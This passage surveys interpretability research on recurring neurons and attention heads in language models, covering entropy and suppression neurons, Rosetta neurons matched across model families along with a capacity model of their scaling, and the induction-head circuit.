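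| Partition neuron | Two large groups pushed in opposite directions (high variance) | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't |

Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium have one of these roles. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the patterns for every neuron, universal or not, in all five GPT-2 medium models, which doesn't require matching neurons between models. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, then the balance shifts suddenly to suppression neurons near the end. These changes are very similar across the five seeds, even though only about 1% of their individual neurons match.

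Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same shift in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is evidence that the shift isn't just an artifact of GPT-2 using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens.

Suppression neurons are, surprisingly, most active when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and keep the prediction from becoming too confident. Many prediction and suppression neurons affect the same set of tokens, so together they may give a better estimate than any of them would alone. Gurnee and colleagues also amend an earlier account in which MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts, arguing that late layers both promote and suppress them.

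### Entropy neurons

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, number 945, has the 15th largest weight norm in the model but the smallest variance in $u$ of any neuron. It therefore has almost no direct effect on the relative size of the logits, which is odd for a last-layer neuron because no later layer can use its output. Gurnee and colleagues traced its effect to the normalisation just before the unembedding:

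$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U \,\frac{x - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[x] + \epsilon}}\right)$$

This step, called LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by its own standard deviation. Suppose that $x$ has $d$ entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the neuron adds a vector $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ that is also centred, is perpendicular to $x$ and has no effect through $W_U$. Ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$, the logits $z$ become

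$$z' = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + a^2 \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 / d}}\; z$$

The added vector doesn't directly change the logits, but it increases the denominator in the normalisation, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. To halve the logits, the added vector must be $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times as long as $x$, which is why the neuron needs large weights.

Shrinking the logits makes the prediction less certain without changing the ranking of the tokens. Here is the effect of halving them in a vocabulary of three tokens.

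| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.867 | 2 | 0.665 |
| B | 2 | 0.117 | 1 | 0.245 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.090 |

Token A remains the most likely and C the least likely, but the entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, rises from 0.44 to 0.83. The loss, $-\ln p$, rises from 0.14 to 0.41 if the right answer is A and falls from 4.14 to 2.41 if it is C. The neuron thus slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and greatly reduces it on confident mistakes.

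Gurnee and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing the neuron's activation at increasingly large values and comparing it with 20 other neurons from the last two layers. The normalisation scale and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron in the preceding layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886) and lowers the entropy. GPT-2 small has an even more pronounced pair. In some cases, raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. This can happen under the formula above if $x$ is not perpendicular to the neuron's output, because adding a vector that partly cancels $x$ shortens the residual stream.

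Fixing an activation at an artificial value doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text, both normally and with the LayerNorm denominator held at its original value. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, which implies that much of the entropy neurons' effect passes through the denominator.

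Stolfo and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons in GPT-2 small write almost exclusively to about a dozen directions in the residual stream that barely affect the logits. The model's unembedding has 768 singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions, and these values drop almost to zero at around the 755th.

Researchers later found entropy neurons in several model families. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) added Mistral and newer versions of some of the models to the list.

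| Family | Models with entropy neurons | Share of their effect that passes through the final normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | small, medium | about 80% in small |
| Pythia | 410M, 1B, 1.4B | 30–40% in 410M and 1B |
| Phi | Phi-1.5, Phi-2 | about 80% in Phi-2 |
| Gemma | 2B | 30–40% |
| Llama | LLaMA2 7B, Llama-3-8B | about 80% in LLaMA2 7B |
| Mistral | 7B | no figure |

The shares, which come from Stolfo and colleagues, show that the type recurs more reliably than its strength. Dropout may account for some of the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training included dropout, and the version with dropout had lower singular values, especially the smallest ten or so. Dropout may therefore help create the unused directions that entropy neurons write to. A large weight norm, which led to the discovery of entropy neurons,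 is not universal either. Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons in the layer, so they dropped weight norm from the definition.

These comparisons show only that the type recurs, because nobody in this line of work matched the activations of an entropy neuron in Llama with those of one in GPT-2. The definition can also be too loose. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, ranked the last-layer neurons of newer chat models by the variance of their logit effects and took the lowest, a method that would select neurons in any model. But they also found that in three models, averaging out the 30 lowest-ranked neurons consistently reduced the entropy of the answers, while averaging out 50 random neurons from the same layer changed almost nothing.

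The clearest test of the mechanism was to remove the normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the changing denominator in GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, briefly retraining the models after each replacement. They confirmed that entropy neurons are inactive in the resulting models. Loss rose by only about 0.03 to 0.1 on text similar to the training data, so GPT-2 can evidently do without this way of regulating confidence, at least after some retraining. On unfiltered text from the Pile, however, the largest altered model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. Without a changing denominator, an unusually long residual stream can produce enormous logits.

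On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small reduces the loss from confident mistakes. In one example from Stolfo and colleagues, it does this when the model reads "Mes" and wrongly predicts "otherapy". The neuron is also highly active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the repeat, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. Entropy fell by up to 70%, and by up to 20% for repeated phrases in natural text. Forcing three induction heads to attend only to the first token substantially reduced the neuron's activation, so its response to repetition depends on those heads. Kuleshova and colleagues found the same dependence in newer chat models answering questions from a supplied text.

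Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. They gave models prompts that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 answered "English", but after the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average activations, it answered "Japanese". Such switches were rare. Of the answers that had matched the model's knowledge, 0.4% switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.2% for random sets of 12 neurons. Of those that had matched neither the model's knowledge nor the context, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3%.

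In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, removing the entropy neurons changed the source of more answers than removing about 99 of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. The count was only about 92 in Pythia-1.4B and 91 in Mistral-7B. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token, which rescaling the logits alone cannot change. The changes in source must therefore come from the neurons' smaller, direct effects on particular tokens, or from the normalisation acting together with those effects.

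Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. These neurons regulate confidence without relying on the normalisation. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. A model with no information about the context does best by predicting those frequencies. One neuron in Pythia-410M moves predictions towards the overall frequencies by suppressing common tokens, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

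Both kinds of neuron adjust next-token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes this adjustment from how a model determines the confidence it states in words.

### Neurons that switch attention heads off

Attention heads often place most of their attention on the first token of the text. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that heads switch off this way, and that certain neurons control this. The attention weights sum to one, so more weight on the first token leaves less for the others. The first token is always the same marker, so a head's output from attending to it is the same for every text. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, that output is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens.

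Suppose a head places 20% of its attention on the first token and 80% on the rest. If a neuron raises the first token's attention score enough to bring its share to 90%, the other tokens' share falls from 80% to 10%. Their relative proportions don't change, so each contributes an eighth of what it did before. To do this, the neuron must add about 3.6 to the first token's score before the softmax, which multiplies the odds of attending to that token by 36.

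To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a score for every pair of a neuron and a head in a later layer:

$$h = w_{\text{out}}^\top\, W_Q^\top\, k_{\text{BOS}}$$

Here $w_{\text{out}}$ is scaled to length one, $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix, and $k_{\text{BOS}}$ is the key vector that the head computes for the first token. Neurons with a positive score are called attention-deactivation neurons. Their output makes the current token's query more similar to that key, so the head attends more to the first token. A negative score means the neuron reduces the head's attention to the first token, activating the head.

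Weights alone show only what a neuron could do, so Gurnee and colleagues checked the effect on real text. They took the layer 4 neuron with the highest score for a particular head in layer 5, deleted its contribution from that head's input, and changed nothing else. The head then attended less to the first token and its output grew. They gave five more examples, covering both activation and deactivation. The evidence that this role recurs is weaker than for the others, because they studied individual cases in GPT-2 medium and did not count such neurons across the five seeds or compare other model families.

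### Near-duplicates

The near-duplicates among universal neurons, such as the 105 for the beginning of a text, seem wasteful, since a single neuron with larger output weights could do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues offer five possible explanations:

- Weight decay might make it cheaper to spread a computation over several neurons. If a neuron's input vector has length $r$ and its output vector has length $s$, the penalty is proportional to $r^2 + s^2$. Two copies with half the output weight each cost $2r^2 + s^2/2$, which is less only if $s$ is more than about 1.4 times $r$.
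- Dropout rewards redundancy, because a backup copy remains when training randomly switches off the original. But these models applied dropout to the output of the whole MLP layer and not to individual neurons, which weakens the explanation.
- The extra neurons might be leftovers that were useful earlier in training and that training never removed.
- The neurons might share one common feature but each respond to different rare ones as well.
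- The neurons might detect the same feature with independent errors, which partly cancel when their outputs are added. With 105 neurons and fully independent errors, the typical error of the average would be about a tenth of a single neuron's.

Gurnee and colleagues favour the last two explanations because so few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights. The unigram neurons that respond differently to "an" as a word and "an" inside a word also suggest that some apparent duplicates handle different cases. But universal neurons have more similar weights than other neurons, so simple redundancy is probably also part of the explanation.

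### What happens when universal neurons are removed

Ablation experiments on five GPT-2 small runs found that removing universal neurons significantly affects predictions, as measured by the loss, which is consistent with these neurons' large weights. Removing other neurons as a control caused minimal change, but this does not show that all the others are dispensable. Only about 2,100 of the 36,864 neurons in each model were universal at the 0.5 threshold. Removing the other 34,800 or so would leave each MLP layer with an average of only about 175 working neurons out of 3,072, and it is not believable that predictions would then change only minimally. The control result is much easier to believe if the experiment removed only a small sample of the other neurons.

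A fair comparison would remove the same number of non-universal neurons as universal ones, from the same layers, and repeat this with many random samples. Tighidet and colleagues did most of this for entropy neurons, comparing them with 100 random sets of equal size from the same layer. For universal neurons, the samples should also have similar weight norms. Otherwise, removing the universal neurons might do more damage simply because they have larger weights.

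Removing one of several near-duplicate neurons may change little because the others still detect the feature, while removing the whole group could do far more damage than the individual results suggest. Removing a previous-token neuron may also change little, since other parts of the network may supply the same information. Ablating universal neurons one at a time could therefore badly underestimate the importance of the features they detect.

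## Neurons shared between model families and sizes

A smaller share of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the share keeps falling as models grow. Few large models have been trained from several random seeds. Different model families split text into different tokens, so their activations can't be matched token by token. The number of correlations to compute also grows with the square of the number of neurons.

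Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that larger models represent features more sparsely on average, but the effect of size varied between features. Some gained a dedicated neuron in larger models, some split into finer features, and many stayed the same or appeared or disappeared more or less at random.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, is the broadest comparison so far, covering models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families. The models have about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40 thousand to 2 million neurons. They were paired by similar size, such as Pythia-160M with OPT-125M and OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B, and each pair was run on about 10 million tokens of the Pile. Larger models had more neurons with a counterpart in the other model of the pair, but these neurons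 made up a smaller share of the total.

### Matching neurons across families

To compare models that split text into different tokens, Dravid and colleagues aligned the tokens by their byte positions in the original text. Suppose that one model splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer", and another splits it into "to", "ken" and "izer". Both have a boundary after the fifth byte, so the word becomes two aligned spans, "token" and "izer". If a neuron in the second model has an activation of 2 on "to" and 4 on "ken", its activation for the first span is their average, 3. Each neuron in either model then has one activation per span, so one can correlate neurons across the models as usual. Averaging makes a neuron that responds only to "ken" look weaker and less specific than it is.

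They then looked for Rosetta neurons. Two neurons from different models form a Rosetta pair if each is the neuron in its own model that correlates most with the other. The method comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), which matched image generators with image-recognition models on 1,600 generated images. Its rule was looser, as each neuron only had to be among the other's five closest. This typically yielded about 50 shared concepts, including object parts, colours and contours.

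Mutual matching sets no minimum correlation. A pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.3 counts if neither has a better match, while a pair with a correlation of 0.9 doesn't count if either has a better one. Mutual matching also handles near-duplicate neurons differently than excess correlation does, which is the measure behind the 1–5% figure for GPT-2. If one model has 105 similar neurons that respond to the beginning of a text and the other has only one, all 105 could have high excess correlations, but only one of them can be in a Rosetta pair.

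The measured share of neurons that models have in common depends heavily on the definition used. Gurnee and colleagues found that 1.26% of Pythia-160M's neurons were universal, whereas 8.6% have a Rosetta partner in a second seed of the same model. Figures based on the two definitions therefore can't be combined into a single trend.

### Sublinear growth

Dravid and colleagues fitted the number of Rosetta neurons $R$ with a power law in the number of neurons $N$, averaged over the two models:

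$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{R}{N} = c\,N^{\alpha - 1}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about 4 times as many Rosetta neurons ($10^{0.6}$), and their share falls to about 0.4 times its original value ($10^{-0.4}$). From 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, the number of Rosetta neurons would rise about tenfold and their share would fall to about a fifth of its original value.

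The clearest counts come from pairs of Pythia seeds, which share their architecture and training data.

| Model | Neurons | Rosetta neurons after training | Share | Rosetta neurons before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 51 |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% | 101 |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 143 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 97 |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 106 |

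The fitted exponent for the trained models is 0.68. The Pythia models in the last two rows have the same numbers of neurons as GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, where the share of universal neurons also fell with size. But the number of universal neurons in the GPT-2 models fell too, from about 1,530 to 1,253, while the number of Rosetta neurons in the Pythia models rose by nearly two thirds. The counts alone don't show whether the larger Pythia model has more matches of every strength or whether its additional matches are mostly weak ones that would fail a threshold.

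Comparing models from different families reduces the number of matches surprisingly little. In Pythia-160M, 2,672 neurons (7.2%) have a Rosetta partner in the smallest GPT-2, only 15% fewer than have one in another Pythia seed. These figures count pairs and don't measure how well they match. When Dravid and colleagues applied a stricter test, keeping only neurons with partners in two other families, the number of neurons still followed a sublinear power law.

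The fits have $R^2$ values of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, but some use very little data. The comparison of Pythia with GPT-2 has three pairs of models, and a rising line with two free parameters will often fit three points well. The comparisons of OPT with Pythia and with Qwen-2.5 have six and five pairs, respectively. The strongest evidence for the law is that separate combinations of families gave similar exponents. Vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters also gave exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7, although one family, DINOv3, showed no clear trend. DINOv3's training pushes intermediate representations to keep some of their earlier statistics, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged over neurons.

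### Could the matches be chance?

Mutual matches can easily arise by chance. If the correlations between two models with $N$ neurons each were independent random numbers, each pair would have the highest correlation for both of its neurons with probability $1/(2N-1)$. There are $N^2$ pairs, so about $N/2$ of them would be mutual matches, and about half of each model's neurons would have a partner.

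Dravid and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they matched untrained networks and found few pairs, with no consistent growth with size (last column of the table). In the second, they matched trained networks but shuffled the text positions for one of the two, so each neuron kept the same set of activations but these no longer lined up with the other model's text. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and their number did not grow systematically with size. That count is far below $N/2$, presumably because a few neurons are the best chance match for very many others, and each of those few has only one best match itself.

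These controls rule out the matching procedure as the source of the growth, but they are less informative about loose matches. Two neurons that both respond to computer code in general might be each other's best match even if one responds most strongly to Python and the other to HTML. Shuffling the text destroys this broad resemblance along with any closer one. Neither control uses the randomly mixed signals used for excess correlation, which would be a stricter comparison because they preserve the broad resemblance.

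Dravid and colleagues also checked whether larger models have more Rosetta neurons only because they trained differently. All the Pythia sizes saw about the same number of tokens at each step, so one can compare them after equal amounts of training data. From step 25,000 to the final step, 143,000, the exponent stayed at 0.68 or 0.69.

At step 1,000, the two larger models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, had 5,192 and 9,770 Rosetta neurons, far more than at the end of training. By step 10,000 these numbers had fallen to 2,905 and 3,787, and they later partly recovered. De Varda and colleagues found a similar early peak in the alignment of residual-stream coordinates. Perhaps separately trained models first learn the same simple statistics of text and then diverge, though neither set of results tests this.

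### Why the share might fall

Dravid and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation in which features compete to be represented cleanly by single neurons. The idea builds on *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which treats a network's capacity as limited and examines how training should divide it among features.

The model first assumes that there are always more features than neurons, however large the network. If $r = 1$ is the feature most useful for reducing the loss, $r = 2$ the next and so on, it also assumes that usefulness falls as a power of rank:

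$$w_r = C\,r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$. This is the variance that the feature contributes to its cleanest neuron, divided by all the other variance in that neuron, including some noise. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. The network chooses the scores to solve

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

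where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a neuron has diminishing returns: raising a score from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 1 to 3, or from 3 to 7. Dravid and colleagues derive this by treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature, with everything else in the neuron as Gaussian noise. An ideal observer who reads the neuron then learns $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+s_r)$ about the feature. The linear budget follows from two further assumptions, that the average variance per neuron stays bounded as networks grow and that the noise in each neuron never falls below a fixed level.

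The rest is calculus. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, because otherwise the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. The derivative of the benefit, $w_r/(1+s_r)$, is therefore the same for all these features. If $r_0$ is the cutoff rank at which the score reaches zero, this gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad \text{for } r \ge r_0$$

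Features beyond the cutoff can still be present in the network, but only spread thinly over many neurons. To find the cutoff, one treats rank as continuous and adds up the scores until they exhaust the budget:

$$\int_1^{r_0} s_r\,dr = \frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1 = \kappa N$$

For large networks the term $r_0^{\beta}$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. Dravid and colleagues count a feature as a Rosetta neuron if its score is at least a threshold $\tau$. They take $\tau > 1$, so that the feature accounts for more than half of the neuron's variance and no two features can qualify for the same neuron. The last rank to qualify is $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, a fixed fraction of $r_0$, so the number of Rosetta neurons also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

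With $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the budget equation simplifies to $N = (r_0 - 1)^2$. Here is the result for two invented networks with a threshold of 3.

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank | 101 | 1,001 |
| Features with a score of at least 3 | about 50 | about 500 |
| Isolation score of the tenth feature | about 100 | about 10,000 |

Models with a hundred times as many neurons have only ten times as many Rosetta neurons, because much of the extra capacity goes to making the most useful features even cleaner.

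The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply that $\beta$ is between about 1.4 and 2. This fit is weak evidence for the model, because $\beta$ is inferred from the exponents the model was meant to explain, and any $\beta$ above 1 gives sublinear growth. An independent estimate of $\beta$ would be a better test. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which Dravid and colleagues cite for the power law, assumes that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill in order of how often they are useful. In this theory, the frequencies fall as rank to the power $-(a+1)$, where $a$ is the exponent with which the loss falls as models grow. Michaud and colleagues measured $a$ as about 0.083 in Pythia models, which gives a $\beta$ of 1.083. The Rosetta exponent would then be 0.92, well above the observed range, and ten times the neurons would bring more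 than eight times the Rosetta neurons.

The conflict may not invalidate the capacity model, because a feature's usefulness in that model also depends on factors other than frequency, such as how much the feature improves a prediction. But the conflict means that $\beta$ is, for now, inferred from the Rosetta counts themselves.

The assumption that features always outnumber neurons also matters. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied small networks with a fixed number of features. The number of monosemantic neurons rose with network size, but their fraction peaked when there was one neuron per feature. So the fraction doesn't necessarily fall as a network grows, even when the network has fewer neurons than features.

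The theory also implies a minimum correlation that the actual matching does not impose. If a feature has the same score $s$ in two models and the rest of each neuron is unrelated, the theory gives the two neurons a correlation of $s/(1+s)$, so the threshold $\tau > 1$ requires a correlation above 0.5. To address this gap, Dravid and colleagues ran a simulation in which they gave pairs of artificial networks the isolation scores that the theory predicts. Mutual matching recovered the expected exponents to within about 0.05. This supports mutual matching as a way to find well-isolated features, but it can't show that real training divides capacity in this way, because the researchers built that division into the simulation.

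### Growing selectivity

The capacity model also predicts that the average isolation of Rosetta neurons grows as $N^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$, while the average isolation of the remaining features shrinks towards zero. Dravid and colleagues call this widening gap the neuron polarization effect. It does not follow simply from the falling share of Rosetta neurons. If the number of Rosetta neurons grows as $N^{0.6}$, their average isolation should grow as $N^{0.4}$, or about 2.5 times for every tenfold increase in neurons.

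No one can measure isolation directly in a real language model, because no one has a full list of the model's features. As a proxy, Dravid and colleagues used the kurtosis of each neuron's effects on the vocabulary, which is high when a neuron strongly affects only a few tokens, as prediction neurons do. They subtracted 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero. In Pythia, the average for Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero. The same pattern appeared in OPT and Qwen-2.5. It also appeared in Pythia when they measured the kurtosis of the neurons' pre-activations, which reflects what a neuron responds to rather than what it outputs.

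High vocabulary kurtosis is loosely associated with monosemanticity. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) examined neurons that other researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B, so 5–10% of random neurons scored higher than a typical concept neuron.

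The measure is also least informative in the early layers. Avrahamy and colleagues found that high kurtosis is concentrated in the middle and final layers, where neurons are closer to the output. An early neuron could respond to only one word and still have low vocabulary kurtosis, because it writes information for later layers to use. If larger models had more of their Rosetta neurons in late layers, the neurons' average kurtosis would rise even if none became more selective. Dravid and colleagues found no consistent shift toward late layers, and Pythia-6.9B has relatively many Rosetta neurons in its early layers, which should lower its average.

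A neuron with low kurtosis can still be interpretable. Avrahamy and colleagues slightly rotated neurons' weight vectors to search for nearby vectors with high kurtosis. Many neurons yielded several such vectors, each tied to a recognizable concept. Removing one of these directions from a neuron's input weights could suppress its response to the corresponding concept while leaving other responses intact. A non-Rosetta neuron with a kurtosis near zero may therefore be a mixture of several interpretable features.

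Average kurtosis is also sensitive to extreme values. A neuron that affected exactly one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a kurtosis of about 50,000, enough to raise the average of 5,000 neurons by 10. Real neurons are not that extreme, but a small group of very selective neurons could still account for most of the rise in the average. A median would help show whether this is the case.

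In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite trend. They sampled 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how far each neuron's activation on the type of text that affects it most departs from its average. The departures were smaller in larger models, which they interpret as declining monosemanticity.

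The two results are compatible. Rosetta neurons make up a small share of a random sample, and that share falls with model size, so the typical neuron can become less selective while Rosetta neurons become more selective. At the shares found between Pythia seeds, a sample of 1,000 neurons would include about 125 Rosetta neurons in Pythia-70M and 53 in Pythia-410M. Wang and colleagues also used broad categories, such as which programming language a text is in. A neuron in a larger model that responds only to one Python construction could therefore score lower on this test than a less selective neuron that responds to all Python code.

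### Code, mathematics and a JavaScript neuron

If larger models isolate features further down the ranking, their additional Rosetta neurons should respond to rarer things. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that most strongly activated each Rosetta neuron and sorted these passages into five kinds of text. They divided each kind's share of the passages by its share of all tokens. Code makes up about 12% of the tokens, for example, so a model in which 24% of the top passages were code would score 2 for code.

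In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics were increasingly overrepresented among the passages that most strongly activated Rosetta neurons, while general prose and conversation declined. All the models were trained on the same mixture of text, so the shift was not due to more code in the larger models' training data. Random samples of 1,000 non-Rosetta neurons showed no shift. Qwen-2.5 gave similar results. The finding covers only the passages that activate each neuron most, so a neuron whose top 20 passages are all code may still respond moderately to many other kinds of text.

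Dravid and colleagues used individual neurons in Pythia-6.9B to select code from a dataset. They first asked a language model to label the model's neurons based on the passages in the Pile that activated them most. They then chose the most strongly activated Rosetta neuron labelled as responding to JavaScript, which was in layer 16, and the most strongly activated non-Rosetta neuron with that label in the same layer. For each neuron, they ranked the functions in CodeSearchNet, a collection of code in six programming languages, by average activation and kept the top functions up to 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection.

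They scored the selections with F1, which combines the fraction of selected functions that are JavaScript with the fraction of all JavaScript functions that were selected. They also trained the largest GPT-2 model further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Selection method | F1 | Perplexity after training |
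|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta neuron detected nearly all the JavaScript. It performed as well as prompting Pythia-6.9B to name the language of each function, and it was twice as fast because the computation could stop at layer 16 of 32. A standard filtering method given examples of JavaScript scored only 0.83.

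The non-Rosetta neuron favoured web code in general, including a lot of PHP. The data it selected had an F1 almost as low as that of the random selection but was considerably more useful for training, presumably because some of that code resembles JavaScript. The gap in F1 therefore exaggerates the practical difference between the two neurons. The experiment also tested only one neuron of each kind, so it can't show how often a Rosetta neuron would beat a non-Rosetta neuron with the same label. It does show that matching neurons across models on ordinary text, without JavaScript labels, can find a very precise JavaScript detector.

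### Removing the shared neurons

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether a model depends on its Rosetta neurons. They set the activations of the 2,672 neurons that Pythia-160M shares with GPT-2 to zero and measured perplexity on the Pile. For comparison, they did the same with five random samples of non-Rosetta neurons, each with the same number of neurons and the same distribution over layers. Removing the Rosetta neurons made predictions much worse, out of proportion to their small share of the network.

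This is a fairer comparison than the ablations of universal neurons in GPT-2, but it still doesn't control for the size of the neurons' weights. Setting activations to zero can also do more harm than replacing them with their averages, particularly for neurons that are usually active. The experiment used only one small model, so it doesn't show whether a 30-billion-parameter model depends as heavily on its Rosetta neurons, which are a much smaller share of the total.

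## Previous-token heads and induction heads

Types of attention head also recur across models, and two of the best-documented types work together. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Elhage and colleagues first described the pair in two-layer models without MLP layers.

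### How the two heads work together

Given the text "Ada Lovelace met Ada", with each word as one token, a model that has never seen the name can still guess that "Lovelace" comes next. A head in the first layer can't identify "Lovelace" as the position to attend to, because the score for attending to a position depends only on the vectors at that position and the current one, and the vector at "Lovelace" contains nothing about the preceding word until a previous-token head adds it.

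| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | nothing useful |
| 2 | Lovelace | "preceded by Ada" |
| 3 | met | "preceded by Lovelace" |
| 4 | Ada | "preceded by met" |

In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 4 matches the mark "preceded by Ada" at position 2. If the match has an attention score of 6 and the other three positions score 0, the softmax puts 99% of the attention on position 2. The head's OV circuit then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "Lovelace".

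If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the previous token, the part of the induction head's score that does this is, apart from scaling and normalisation,

$$x_d^\top \,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,(W_O' W_V')\, x_{s-1}$$

Here $d$ is the current position, $s$ is the position the head might attend to, and the primes mark the matrices of the previous-token head. That head copies information about token $s-1$ into position $s$, and the induction head's QK circuit compares this information with the current token. The score is high when token $s-1$ is the same as the current token, whatever that token is, so the circuit also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

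Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this account by changing the architecture. They let each head use a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a trained number for each head and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads or show the sudden improvement in using earlier text that deeper models do. One-layer models with mixed keys did show this improvement, and two-layer models with mixed keys showed it earlier in training than ordinary two-layer models.

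In a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a test of how well the simple description fits real heads. His team replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple induction rule recovered only about 65%, and extending the rule to also match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The simple description therefore fit the previous-token head almost exactly but left out some of what the induction head did.

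The circuit can also depend on parts outside the two heads. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, studied a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. A previous-token head can attend by position, regardless of the tokens, by using a vector that is the same at every position. In their model, the first MLP layer supplied this vector. When they set that layer's output to zero, one head's share of attention on the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they instead replaced the output with its average, the share was 1.00.

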